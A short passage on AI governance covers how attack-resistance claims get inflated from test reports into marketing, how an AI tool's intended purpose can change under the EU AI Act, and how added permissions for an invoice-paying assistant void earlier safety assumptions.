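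Claims about attacks often become broader as they pass from one document to the next. A test report might state that three teams each spent 200 hours on the assistant without finding an attack. The summary for managers then describes it as resistant to attack, and the sales brochure says that nobody can trick it into paying. Each writer may have meant to simplify, but the brochure makes a claim about every possible attacker based on 600 hours of work. The firm can prevent this by giving the number of teams and hours in the same sentence as the result.

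Changes in permissions are easy to miss because the product keeps its name. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a company whose staff start using Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, to screen job applicants' CVs. This would change Copilot's intended purpose for that company, which could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The article gives August 2026 as the expected start date for the high-risk rules, but they were later postponed, so companies have more time to look for such uses.

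The AI Act calls a change a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. A worst-case guarantee needs a stricter rule, because a change can make new situations reachable without altering the purpose. When an administrator lets the invoice assistant edit supplier records, as in the earlier example, its purpose is still to pay invoices. But two of the six assumptions are now false, and the claim about reachable situations no longer covers anything the assistant does until somebody removes the permission and checks the records it changed.
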